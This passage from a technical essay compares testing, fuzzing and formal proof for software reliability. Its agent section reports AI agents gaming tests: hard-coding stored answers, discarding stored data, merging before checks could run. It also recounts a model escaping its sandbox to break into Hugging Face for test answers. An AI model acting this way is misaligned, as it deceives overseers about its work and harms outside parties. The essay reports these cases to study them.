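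Property-based testing replaces the expected result with a rule that must hold for every input. For `sort`, the rule would be Sorted and Perm, written as ordinary code. A tool such as QuickCheck or Hypothesis generates thousands of random lists, and when one breaks the rule, it looks for a smaller list that also breaks it. The programmer has to write much the same specification as for a proof, but no invariants. What this leaves uncovered depends on how rare the bug's trigger is. If a fraction *p* of the generated inputs triggers a bug, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is

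```
(1 − p)ⁿ
```

For a bug that affects one input in a million, 1,000 tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it.

Some bugs appear only on inputs that tests never include. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle position, which programmers used to calculate as (low + high) / 2. In a list of more than about a billion items, the sum can exceed the largest signed 32-bit integer and turn negative. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the version in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that it had contained this bug for about nine years. Random lists of a few hundred items would never have exposed it. A proof would have exposed it, but only if the proof modelled the machine's limited integers. Keles points out in an essay on AI and formal verification that proof assistants traditionally reason about numbers that can't overflow.

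### Fuzzing

Fuzzing also runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, but it usually checks only for crashes, so nobody has to write a specification. Most modern fuzzers are guided by coverage. They start with a few sample inputs, change them at random, and keep any changed input that reaches code no earlier input had reached. If a program accepts only files that start with a particular four-byte marker, a random guess is right about once in 4 billion tries. But if the program checks the marker one byte at a time, each correct byte takes the fuzzer into new code, and the fuzzer can find all four in a few thousand tries. Developers usually compile the program with extra checks so that silent memory corruption also causes a crash.

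Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 in response to Heartbleed. It is a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. By Google's count in May 2025, it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Each project needs a harness, a short program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. Once the harness is written, fuzzing mainly takes computer time. An engineer can sometimes reuse the harness as the starting point for a proof.

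Fuzzing misses wrong answers that don't cause a crash and bugs in code that no harness reaches. In 2024, Google used AI to write new harnesses and found 26 vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz covered. One, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades. Google concluded that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it.

### Cedar and testing against a proved model

Differential testing can detect wrong answers without a separate rule for what is right. It runs two programs on the same input and reports any difference in their outputs, as Csmith did with C compilers. One of the two can be a reference model, which is a simple executable description of correct behaviour. For example, selection sort could be the reference model for a heavily optimised `sort`. Differential testing misses errors on inputs that nobody tries and errors that both programs share, such as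 those from misreading what users wanted in the same way.

Amazon used this method to connect a proof to production code, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes. Developers use Amazon's Cedar language to write policies about who may do what in an application, and Cedar's engine decides whether to allow each request. The team wrote a readable, executable model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, including that no request is allowed if any policy forbids it. They wrote the production version separately in Rust, then ran both on large numbers of random policies and requests and investigated every disagreement. They used property-based tests for parts of the Rust code with no counterpart in the model.

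Work on the proofs uncovered 4 bugs in the component that checks policies for mistakes, and random testing uncovered 21 more across Cedar, so a proved model and careful programmers weren't enough to get the production code right. The two counts don't measure the relative effectiveness of proof and testing, because the tests covered more code, including the more complicated Rust version.

Cedar's theorems apply only to the Lean model. The Rust code could still differ from it on some input that the tests never generated, so the quality of the random inputs matters a great deal, and maintaining it takes continuing work. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) cites several changes that the team made to its tests this year, including one that made the generated hierarchies of entity types smaller. Because the Rust is tested rather than proved correct, Amazon can optimise it without repairing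 a proof after each change.

### When an AI agent writes the tests or optimises against them

A test is useful partly because it is an independent description of what the code should do. If one agent misunderstands the task and writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same mistake, and the tests can pass anyway. The agent can also test the wrong things. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project in which an agent wrote 154 tests, none of which covered the site's core function. The agent also merged its changes just before the automatic checks started, when nothing could block them yet.

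Even good tests lose some value if the agent can run them repeatedly and adjust its code until they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task had a written specification, visible tests of individual features, and hidden tests that combined those features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while the hidden tests used both in a single query.

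The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the coding agent Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the team organised its search for solutions. Large gaps were more common on bigger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only a modest part of the variation. In one run, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the test programs and returned stored answers.

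That compiler is a clear case of specification gaming, in which an AI agent passes a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as gaming (they call it "reward hacking"), which seems too broad, since honest mistakes in how features interact would produce the same gap. But the effect is similar for someone relying on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so today's best agents would probably do better than those in the study.

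### The database that stopped storing data

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a case from their own work at Berkeley in which an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it would have lost a real user's data because it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its test data from a starting number by a predictable rule, so the agent's program kept only that number and recalculated whatever value the benchmark requested.

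Krentsel and colleagues trace this to two gaps. The written requirements left out that the store must keep whatever values it receives, and the test data was predictable in a way that real data isn't. They argue that a proof can't close either gap. That is true in general, but formal specification would probably have helped here. The obvious specification of a key-value store requires that for every name *k* and every value *v*, reading *k* after saving *v* under it returns *v*, provided nothing has overwritten it since. The seed trick fails this specification because it works only for the benchmark's values.

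Agents can game a benchmark even when their code is formally verified. GenDB-V is a database engine that AI agents wrote and formally verified, with reported speedups of 22 to 61 times over established systems. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) found that most of the largest gains came from data structures that the agents had prepared in advance for each benchmark query. In another mode, the agents had hard-coded the benchmark's rule for numbering customers and orders. The code checks that the data follows this rule, so the shortcut can coexist with a proof that the answers are correct. The proof did not cover speed, and the benchmark was a poor guide to the engine's speed on other data.

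There are partial remedies. Luu, in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, reports that an agent tuned a text-search engine so closely to one benchmark that the engine did badly elsewhere. When told there was also a hidden benchmark, the agent made the improvements more general. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) grades coding agents partly on altered versions of public tests, whose answers they can't have memorised. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, added an adversarial auditor, an agent that looks for new tests to break each candidate database. With it, their system beat the best existing database in all 18 configurations they tried, by up to 4.6 times. An agent working without the auditor either gamed the benchmark or produced slower code. Krentsel and colleagues point out that more AI reviewers help less if they all work from the same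 incomplete requirements.

### Is testing enough for most software?

In 1996 Tony Hoare, who had helped found program verification, published a paper asking how software had become so reliable without proof. He credited design reviews, wide-ranging tests, years of fixing errors in products in use, and programs built to tolerate some faults. He thought proof had played only a small direct part, although its ideas had influenced good practice.

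Some developers now make a similar case for AI-written code. AI agents wrote all of DoltLite, a version of the SQLite database with added version control, and its developer at DoltHub (2026) relies on test suites instead of reading the code. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports much better quality from heavy testing without code review than from any process that relied on review. Both are accounts of individual experience, and neither compares testing with proof.

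Keles gives more general reasons to keep testing. Most programs have no formal specification, so there is nothing to prove them against. Some properties, such as speed on a particular processor, are easy to measure but very hard to model. Testing also helps people write proofs. When a proof attempt fails, the theorem may be false or the prover may not have found the right argument yet, and a random test can show that the theorem is false by finding a counterexample. Keles favours combining testing with proof, as Cedar does.

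The argument from experience is strongest for accidental failures. If a program handles *n* randomly chosen inputs without a failure, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, since (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is roughly 0.05. A million successes imply fewer than about three failures per million. But this assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones, and attackers deliberately choose inputs that don't. Exploiting Heartbleed required a message whose stated length was greater than its actual length. Normal software never sends such a message, so years of successful use provided almost no evidence about what one would do.

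AI agents can carry out this search too. Krentsel and colleagues recount that in July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a security test found a previously unknown flaw in the software that confined it. The model used the flaw to reach the internet and broke into the company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

Defenders can use the same search methods, and a fuzzer or a memory-safe language could have stopped Heartbleed without a full proof. But because an attacker needs only one serious flaw, defenders have to find them all. Keles notes that researchers still find bugs in SQLite, which has millions of tests. Such remaining bugs may be acceptable in a program that faces no attackers and whose failures are easy to repair. The table below compares these methods with a full functional proof.

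| Method | What a pass establishes | Main cost | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checking | No operation gets the wrong kind of value, apart from any loopholes in the language | Writing types | Wrong results of the right type |
| Rust's ownership rules | No memory corruption, if any `unsafe` code is sound | Learning Rust, replacing old code | Logic errors, crashes, mistakes in `unsafe` code |
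| Unit tests | Right results on the chosen inputs | Little, now that AI can write them | Inputs nobody thought of |
| Property-based testing | No broken rule on the random inputs tried | Writing the rule and an input generator | Rare triggers, anything the rule omits |
| Fuzzing | No crash on the inputs tried | A harness and computer time | Wrong answers without a crash, code the harness doesn't reach |
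| Differential testing against a reference model | No disagreement on the inputs tried | Writing and maintaining the model | Rare triggers, errors the model shares |
| Full functional proof | Results match the specification on every input | For seL4, 23 lines of proof per line of C | Errors in the specification, false assumptions |

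## What does a proof of a single property add?

A proof of a single property covers every input, as a full functional proof does. It can require almost no specification work, because some properties are worth having in any program.

### One statement for every program

The most widely useful of these properties is the absence of run-time errors. Such a program never reads or writes outside the memory it owns, never divides by zero and never overflows a number where the language forbids it. The programming language already defines these faults, so nobody has to work out what the program is for. The statement "no input causes a run-time error" applies unchanged to a video player and a braking controller. Proving it also gives a stronger guarantee than Rust's compiler does, because the proof shows that an out-of-bounds array index never occurs.

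The proof often gets shorter too. The invariant for selection sort needed three clauses about order and permutation. To prove that the program never reads outside the list, we only need to show that k and m always lie between 0 and n − 1. But if a program uses the result of a lookup as an array position, the proof must show that the lookup returns valid positions, which is already part of what the lookup should do.

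A `sort` that always returns the empty list never crashes, so "never crashes" is close to useless as the only specification for new code. An AI agent that had to meet it could leave out whatever was hard to prove. The property is much more useful for existing code, which people already use and test to check that it does what it should.

### Astrée and the Airbus flight controls

In 2003 an analysis tool called Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. Patrick Cousot, Radhia Cousot and colleagues at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris had built the tool for this kind of program. Analyzing the software's 132,000 lines of C took about 80 minutes on a desktop PC. The team moved on to the A380's flight-control software the next year.

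Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on whole ranges of values at once. Take a controller that smooths a sensor reading v, where v lies between −100 and 100:

```
x := 0
repeat every 10 milliseconds:
    read v
    x := 0.9·x + v
```

Following x round by round gives upper bounds of 100, 190, 271 and so on, and never finishes. The tool instead tries a bound M and checks whether it survives one more round. If x lies between −M and M, the next value is at most 0.9M + 100 in either direction. A bound of 100 fails, because the next value could be 190. A bound of 1,000 works, since 0.9 × 1,000 + 100 = 1,000. So "x stays between −1,000 and 1,000" is a loop invariant, and it rules out overflow in any number type with room to spare above 1,000. (The sum ignores rounding, which Astrée takes into account.)

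The method doesn't miss run-time errors of the kinds it covers, but it can raise false alarms because ranges are cruder than the real values. The first version raised about 1,200 false alarms on an earlier program of 75,000 lines. The team cut this to 11 by adding more precise ways to describe values, including ellipses that bound the values in filters common in control software.

That tuning suits flight software, which runs in one endless loop without recursion or dynamic memory allocation. Ordinary libraries often use both, and Astrée's original methods would probably have produced many more false alarms on them. Users also have to trust Astrée itself, because it doesn't produce a proof that a small kernel can check.

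### From fuzz test to theorem

AI agents can now write a separate proof for each program, without a tool specialized for one family of programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are all part of Google's OSS-Fuzz service, so they already had fuzzing harnesses.

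A harness contains most of what such a theorem needs. It fixes which library functions run, and the fuzzer's definition of failure is simply a crash. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the pipeline turns one into a formal statement. It compiles the library and the harness into a single program. For C and C++, it adds run-time checks that turn silent memory corruption and undefined behaviour into a crash. It then combines the program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, which gives a theorem of this form:

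```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB,
and every memory layout and operating-system response in the model,
the program, started on x, exits normally
```

Nobody writes any of this by hand. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

A fuzzer might try billions of inputs, while the theorem covers every possible input under 64 MB. The number of those inputs has more than 150 million digits. The 64 MB limit is a setting, but raising it means regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof.

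"Exits normally" also rules out endless loops. Many harnesses contain their own checks as well. For example, a harness might compress the input, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs. This is a property-based test, and the theorem implies that the round trip works for every input under the limit.

When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new theorem about the patched version. This makes specification gaming possible. According to Lim and colleagues, the pipeline penalises patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. It also logs every patch for an audit.

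### Why the proofs are about machine code

The theorems are about programs compiled for RISC-V processors, which are convenient because their instruction set is small. A program's machine code, together with models of the processor and operating system, fully determines what the program can do, whereas C source code doesn't because the language leaves a lot undefined. Working on the compiled program also removes the need to trust the compiler, and the same method covers libraries in several languages without requiring rewrites.

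The disadvantage is that hardly anyone runs these particular programs. Most people use the libraries on x86 or Arm processors, as Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge, and combine them with glibc, a different version of the standard C library. A bug in the source code would usually show up on every processor, so the proofs are good evidence about the x86 versions too, but anyone who relies on that evidence has to trust a compiler again.

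*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about complete runs of one x86 program linked with glibc. Leip believes it is the first proof of its kind. Before such a program reaches its own code, it executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as its RISC-V counterpart. The routine that compares two strings has 316 instructions in the glibc version Leip worked with, compared with 14 in the simpler library on RISC-V. The theorem assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash during startup.

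### How long the proofs are, and what they found

The RISC-V work covered 239 entry points (one per harness) and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It produced 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions at about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction.

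For comparison, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel, and their proof took about 183 lines per instruction. It covers eight processor cores, interrupts and power failures, which the no-crash proofs leave out. People don't have to read proofs like these, so their length affects computing costs much more than trust.

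Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. OpenNET gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some bugs appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. These libraries were already in a fuzzing programme, so the bugs are direct evidence that proofs can catch what fuzzing misses. The total includes ordinary logic errors as well as security holes, so it is a poor measure of how much danger the proofs removed.

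The guarantees hold only under narrow conditions. The model covers a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in. It leaves out hardware faults and bugs that depend on thread timing. If Claude had to fix a bug first, the theorem applies to the fixed version, so users benefit only once the library's maintainers accept the patch. Claude also failed on some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets so others can try them.

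### One route through each library

Lim and colleagues argue that the biggest gap is in the harnesses. A harness usually calls a few functions in a fixed order, and the theorem covers only that use of the library. They illustrate the problem with an invented library that reads data in pieces:

```
read(len):
    if position ≥ total size:  return
    if len > total size:  len := total size
    copy len bytes, starting at position
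    position := position + len
```

The second check should compare `len` with the number of bytes left, not the total. Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice. The second read runs from position 40 to position 80, 16 bytes past the end. A harness that opens the data, reads once and closes it never triggers the bug, so the no-crash theorem about that harness is true even though the library is unsafe.

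Across 29 of the libraries with published proofs, the harnesses called an average of 22.1% of the public functions. The figure was 58% for zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, a popular library for reading data files. These figures probably understate how much code the proofs cover, since one public function can call many others internally. But a harness may call a function in just one of the many ways that real programs do.

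The proposed remedy is a harness that treats its input as a list of instructions and carries out any legal sequence of calls. This raised average coverage to 89.3% of public functions. But someone now has to specify which sequences are legal. Closing the same file twice may crash even a correct library, and a harness that allowed it would make the theorem false. An AI workflow extracted 234 ordering rules from the libraries' code and documentation, and the researchers reviewed the resulting harnesses by hand. So trying to cover a whole library brings back some of the specification work.

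The proofs also get harder. They need an invariant that holds after every legal call, such as "the position never exceeds the total size", whereas the original proofs could follow one fixed path. Lim and colleagues haven't proved the new harnesses crash-free. They released them as a challenge, and report that ordinary testing with them has already found new bugs.

### Proving that Signal keeps messages secret

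A partial property can also be specific to one program. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. They proved four main ones:

- handshake secrecy: when two people start a conversation, nobody else learns the key they agree on;
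- authentication: a message that appears to come from Alice did come from Alice;
- forward secrecy: someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages;
- post-compromise security: after a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the two devices have exchanged fresh secrets.

The last two come from a mechanism called a ratchet, which keeps replacing the key. In simplified form, each new key is

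```
k′ = H(k, s)
```

where k is the old key, s is a fresh secret that the two devices share, and H is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. A thief who has k′ can't recover k, so earlier messages stay private as long as the devices have deleted the old keys. Without the next fresh secret, the thief can't calculate the next key either.

Cryptographers had analysed such designs before, but a coding mistake can make an implementation of a sound design insecure. The DeepMind proofs connect the security properties to unmodified machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture that most phones use. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe them as the first to do this for a widely used implementation of a cryptographic protocol.

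The machine code came from a small command-line test program linked with `libsignal`. The program sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The proofs therefore don't cover all of `libsignal` or the Signal app. They also leave out key generation, and the four properties offer little protection if an attacker can guess the keys.

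The project took four weeks, and the technical report has nine authors. The report puts the proofs at about 6.5 million lines of Lean, but the summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million".

People have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. That is over five times the length of seL4's abstract specification, though other projects could reuse the processor model. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specifications. The agents picked out about 1% of the codebase for closer human review.

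The team tested the specifications by putting two old bugs back into the test program. The agents proved that each buggy version violated one of the security theorems. This is a good check against vacuous specifications, though two bugs are a small sample.

The symbolic proofs assume that the cryptography is perfect. They let an attacker intercept, alter and replay messages, but not learn anything from an encrypted message without the key. One of these proofs covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future attacker with a quantum computer. The computational proofs are more realistic. They let the attacker run any efficient algorithm and show that an attack is very unlikely to succeed if the underlying ciphers and key exchanges are as hard to break as cryptographers believe. These proofs cover only attackers without quantum computers.

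Secrecy and authentication are still partial properties. A messaging program that never sent anything would have both.

### Bugs that never cause a crash

A logic bug is behaviour that breaks the unwritten rules of how a program should work. For instance, a web forum might let any user delete anyone's posts even though every memory access is valid and every function returns normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A proof that a program never crashes can miss these bugs just as a fuzzer can, because both use the same definition of failure.

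Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find known and new logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. So AI can find some of these bugs without a formal specification. But a search can't show that none are left, and a proof would need somebody to first write down the rules the software should follow.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a no-crash proof would miss. AI agents copied functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean, tested each copy against the original and proved theorems about it. This led to 418 bug reports, of which about 55 describe ways to crash Python or corrupt its memory. The rest, about 87%, describe wrong behaviour that a no-crash proof would have allowed.

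That percentage understates the value of no-crash proofs. Most of the 418 bugs are minor, and memory corruption is much more likely than a wrong answer to let an attacker take over a computer. The share of vulnerabilities that come from memory-safety bugs is a better guide to the security value of these proofs. That share is much lower in Android than the industry norm of about 70%, so a proof of memory safety would prevent a smaller share of vulnerabilities there.

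### Which disasters would it have prevented?

Heartbleed is the clearest case for proving a single property. OpenSSL's "heartbeat" feature let one computer check that another was still connected. The first sent a short text and stated its length, and the second sent the text back. OpenSSL copied as many bytes as the sender claimed to have sent, without checking how many had arrived. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive up to 64 KB of whatever came next in the server's memory, including passwords and private keys.

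A proof that OpenSSL never reads out of bounds would have needed to show that the stated length did not exceed the real one. Nothing in the code ensured this, so the proof would have failed, provided its harness reached the heartbeat code. OpenSSL now has published proofs, but it also has more than 2,000 public functions, so a proof about one harness could easily miss a feature like this.

Even then, the property wouldn't quite have been enough. OpenSSL reused a buffer of more than 16 KB for incoming messages. A request that slightly overstated its length would have returned data left over from earlier messages, but this wouldn't count as an out-of-bounds read because it stayed within the buffer. A fix that only prevented reads past the end of the buffer could have passed the no-crash proof and still leaked data. The real fix compared the stated length with the length of the message.

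The table applies the same question to some other well-known failures.

| Failure | Cause | Would a proof of no run-time errors have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | A security update made a Windows driver read past the end of an array, which crashed about 8.5 million computers | Yes, if it covered every possible update file |
| Ariane 5 rocket, 1996 | A speed reading was too large for a 16-bit number | Only if it assumed the right range of speeds |
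| Apple's "goto fail", 2014 | A duplicated line skipped a signature check on secure connections | No |
| Debian's weak keys, 2006–2008 | An edit to OpenSSL removed almost all the randomness from new keys | No |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | A logging library could download and run code named in a logged message | No |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One server still ran old trading code, which lost over $400 million in 45 minutes | No |

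Ariane 5 shows that a proof's guarantee depends on its precondition. The engineers left the conversion unprotected because the value could never get too large on the trajectories of the older Ariane 4. A proof with Ariane 4's range as its precondition would have succeeded, but Ariane 5 would still have exceeded that range.

The Debian bug began when a maintainer, trying to silence warnings from a memory-checking tool, removed two lines it had flagged. OpenSSL used one of those lines to mix in its random data. Someone who judged the code only by its memory errors would have counted the change as an improvement.

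Other single properties would have caught some of the cases that a no-crash proof misses. "No connection succeeds without a valid signature" rules out Apple's bug, and it resembles the authentication property that DeepMind proved for Signal. "A logged message never causes the program to load code" rules out Log4Shell. These properties are short and easy to name in hindsight, but somebody would have had to think of them before the accident and state them precisely for that program. Knight Capital's failure would have been even harder to catch, because a proof about the new trading code wouldn't have applied to the server that was running the old code.

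In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The software met its requirements, so even a proof of full functional correctness against them would have succeeded.

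## Which software has behaviour that can be fully specified?

Boeing's flight-control software at least had requirements to meet, but much other software has no specification precise enough for anyone to prove anything about its full behaviour.

A program's own code is already a complete specification of its behaviour, but the program meets it by definition, so a proof of that would be worthless. A useful specification has to be independent of the code, so that the code can fail to meet it. It should also be shorter than the code, or at least simpler, so that people can check it more easily.

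*Specifications Don't Exist*, by Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, makes a similar point. Verifying all of the GCC compiler would be absurdly expensive, but CompCert, a verified C compiler, has shown how to do it. Nobody could say what to prove about the Chrome browser. Galois lists five traits of useful specifications: they use fairly simple mathematics, they are easy to reason about, they clearly separate the system from everything else, designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have specifications like this, and they are also the best-known successes of formal verification.

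| Software | Where the specification comes from | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic primitives | A published mathematical definition | Timing and other side channels |
| Compilers | The definitions of the source and target languages | Speed of the compiled program |
| Parsers of standard formats | The format's standard | What to do with slightly broken files |
| Data stores | Rules relating reads to earlier writes | Speed, failing disks |
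| Access control | The meaning of the policy language | Whether the policies are the right ones |

### Five ways to write a specification

*A mathematical function* gives the right output for each input directly. Some encryption software has to multiply large numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The specification takes one line:

```
mul(a, b) = (a · b) mod p
```

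The code is much longer, because it has to split each number into pieces that fit the processor, multiply the pieces and handle the carries. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and prove that it agrees with a library of mathematical definitions. Microsoft does similar work on its SymCrypt library, according to de Moura's *Lean* (2026). Its engineers keep adding optimisations for particular processors, which requires changes to the proofs but not to the mathematical definition of a cipher.

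*A reference model* can also be much shorter than the code. Amazon's Lean model of its access-control language Cedar is about a tenth the size of the production version in Rust. De Moura reports that Amazon compares the two on about 100 million random tests every night, and releases no version unless the model, proofs and tests are up to date. The team proved that "forbid" policies always override "permit" policies, and that no request succeeds without a matching "permit" policy. An engine that refused every request would satisfy both theorems, but it would not match the model, which specifies the exact decision for every request.

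*An inverse operation* undoes another one. Decrypting an encrypted message should return the message, and loading a saved document should return the document.

*An algebraic law* is an equation that relates calls to each other. In a talk about Cryptol, a language for specifying cryptography, Scott (2026) uses the law that flipping all eight bits of a byte twice gives back the original byte. A solver proves it automatically. A function that leaves the byte alone also obeys the law, so one law is rarely enough. But a few laws together can be complete. For a key-value store that only saves and reads, three will do:

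```
get(empty, k)         =  nothing
get(put(s, k, v), k)  =  v
get(put(s, k, v), j)  =  get(s, j)     if j ≠ k
```

Here put(s, k, v) is the store s after saving the value v under the name k. Applying these equations repeatedly gives the result of any read after any series of writes, however long the code is. A production database needs more than these equations, because it also has to handle crashes and simultaneous users. For SQLite, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* suggests proving that a crash during a write can't corrupt the data, and that readers never see a half-finished transaction.

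*An invariant* is a statement that always holds for some piece of data. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) has a good example from Zstandard, a compression format. The decoder moves between numbered states. Each state stands for one symbol, and has a base number and a number of bits to read. Adding the value of those bits to the base gives the next state. In a table of 16 states, the symbol B might have five of them, which lead to these ranges:

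```
0–1     2–3     4–7     8–11     12–15
```

The ranges cover every state exactly once, so exactly one B state leads to each possible next state. The blog's theorem states that this holds for every symbol, that the table has the right size, that each symbol has the right number of states, and that no state leads outside the table. Several language models proved the theorem automatically in about 20 minutes, though they had to rewrite some of the code to make the proof easier.

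The four statements would still hold if someone shuffled the rows of the table, but the decoder would then decode real files incorrectly, because the Zstandard standard fixes the order of the rows. The blog's author also tested the code on three sample tables from the standard, and those tests should catch a shuffle.

Judging by published sizes, a full specification is often not much shorter than the code. seL4's abstract specification is more than half as long as its C code. CompCert's language definitions are about 70% as long as its compilation algorithms, although some of those definitions describe intermediate languages that the final theorem doesn't mention. These specifications are still easier to check than the code because they leave out the data structures and optimisations where many mistakes occur.

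### What the lean-zip theorem proves

The AI-written Lean version of zlib is called lean-zip. It is the best-known recent example of an inverse operation used as a specification. Its main theorem is

```
for every compression level ℓ
and all data d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (1 GiB),
decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d
```

The size limit comes from "fuel", a step counter that guarantees a recursive function will stop. The agent picked enough fuel to complete the proof.

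The theorem holds even for a pair of functions that do nothing, since decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) is then just d. It would also hold if both functions reversed the order of the bytes. Neither pair could read a file made by any other zlib program, so a full specification has to mention the format. Let E(c, d) mean that c is a valid encoding of d under the zlib standard. This has to be a relation and not a function, because the standard allows many encodings of the same data. A full specification is then:

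```
1.  E(compress(d, ℓ), d)   for all d and ℓ
2.  if E(c, d), then decompress(c) = d
3.  if c encodes nothing, decompress(c) reports an error
```

The first two lines imply the round-trip theorem. The do-nothing pair fails line 1, since the word "hello" is not a valid zlib file.

Somebody still has to define E. Senjak (2018) defined it in Coq for Deflate, the compression method inside zlib, and found the official standard hard to read and confusing in places. Senjak had nothing more authoritative to prove the definition against, so tested it on a standard collection of files. Those tests and any later proof could both miss a misreading of the official standard.

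Even this specification doesn't require any compression. Deflate lets a program store data uncompressed, which adds a few bytes, and a "compressor" that always did this would meet all three lines. We also can't require the output to always be smaller than the input, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings. Two inputs would have to share an output, and no decompressor could tell them apart. We would need benchmarks to judge how well a compressor does on typical files.

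lean-zip is a real compressor, and it passed zlib's existing tests before the agent proved the theorem. AI agents have since made it faster, with Lean rechecking the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation, according to Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*. Other libraries were faster still. This is a practical advantage of a specification that stays the same when the code changes: agents can try risky optimisations without a person rereading the program each time.

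The proofs also had gaps that somebody could have filled. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude ran 105 million fuzzing tests on lean-zip. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime library, which every Lean proof about a running program assumes is correct, and a crash in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. If a 156-byte archive listed its contents as several exabytes, the program would try to reserve that much memory. The rule this broke is easy to state, but this part of lean-zip had no theorems.

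### Standards that programs don't follow

A detailed standard doesn't guarantee a usable specification. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) points out that the YAML format for configuration files has a very detailed standard with its own test suite, yet most programs that read YAML don't fully conform to it.

PDF is harder to specify because every reader tries to repair broken files, and each does it differently. They do this because people usually blame the reader when a PDF doesn't open. Galois spent several years working on a formal specification of PDF with the association that maintains the standard. The resulting specification didn't match what real readers do or settle what they should do. In a large collection of PDFs, most files were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad.

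Designers of a new format can avoid this by requiring every program to reject anything that isn't strictly valid. A PDF reader this strict would refuse to open many of its users' documents today.

### When the rules are as long as the program

Business software is harder to specify for a different reason. Blain (2026), in *IRONPROOF*, gives a simplified tax program in COBOL, the language of many older banking and government systems. It picks a rate from a table and multiplies the whole income by it:

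| Income | Rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 47,150 | 12% |
| Up to 100,525 | 22% |
| Up to 191,950 | 24% |
| Above that | 32% |

A full specification is about as long as the program, because it needs the same four rates and three limits, and no shorter principle implies them. It can still catch slips, such as a programmer writing "less than" where the law has "up to". The program would then charge someone who earns exactly 191,950 a tax of 61,424 instead of 46,068, and ordinary tests would probably miss the error. But the specification won't help if the same person misreads the law and writes both the specification and the program.

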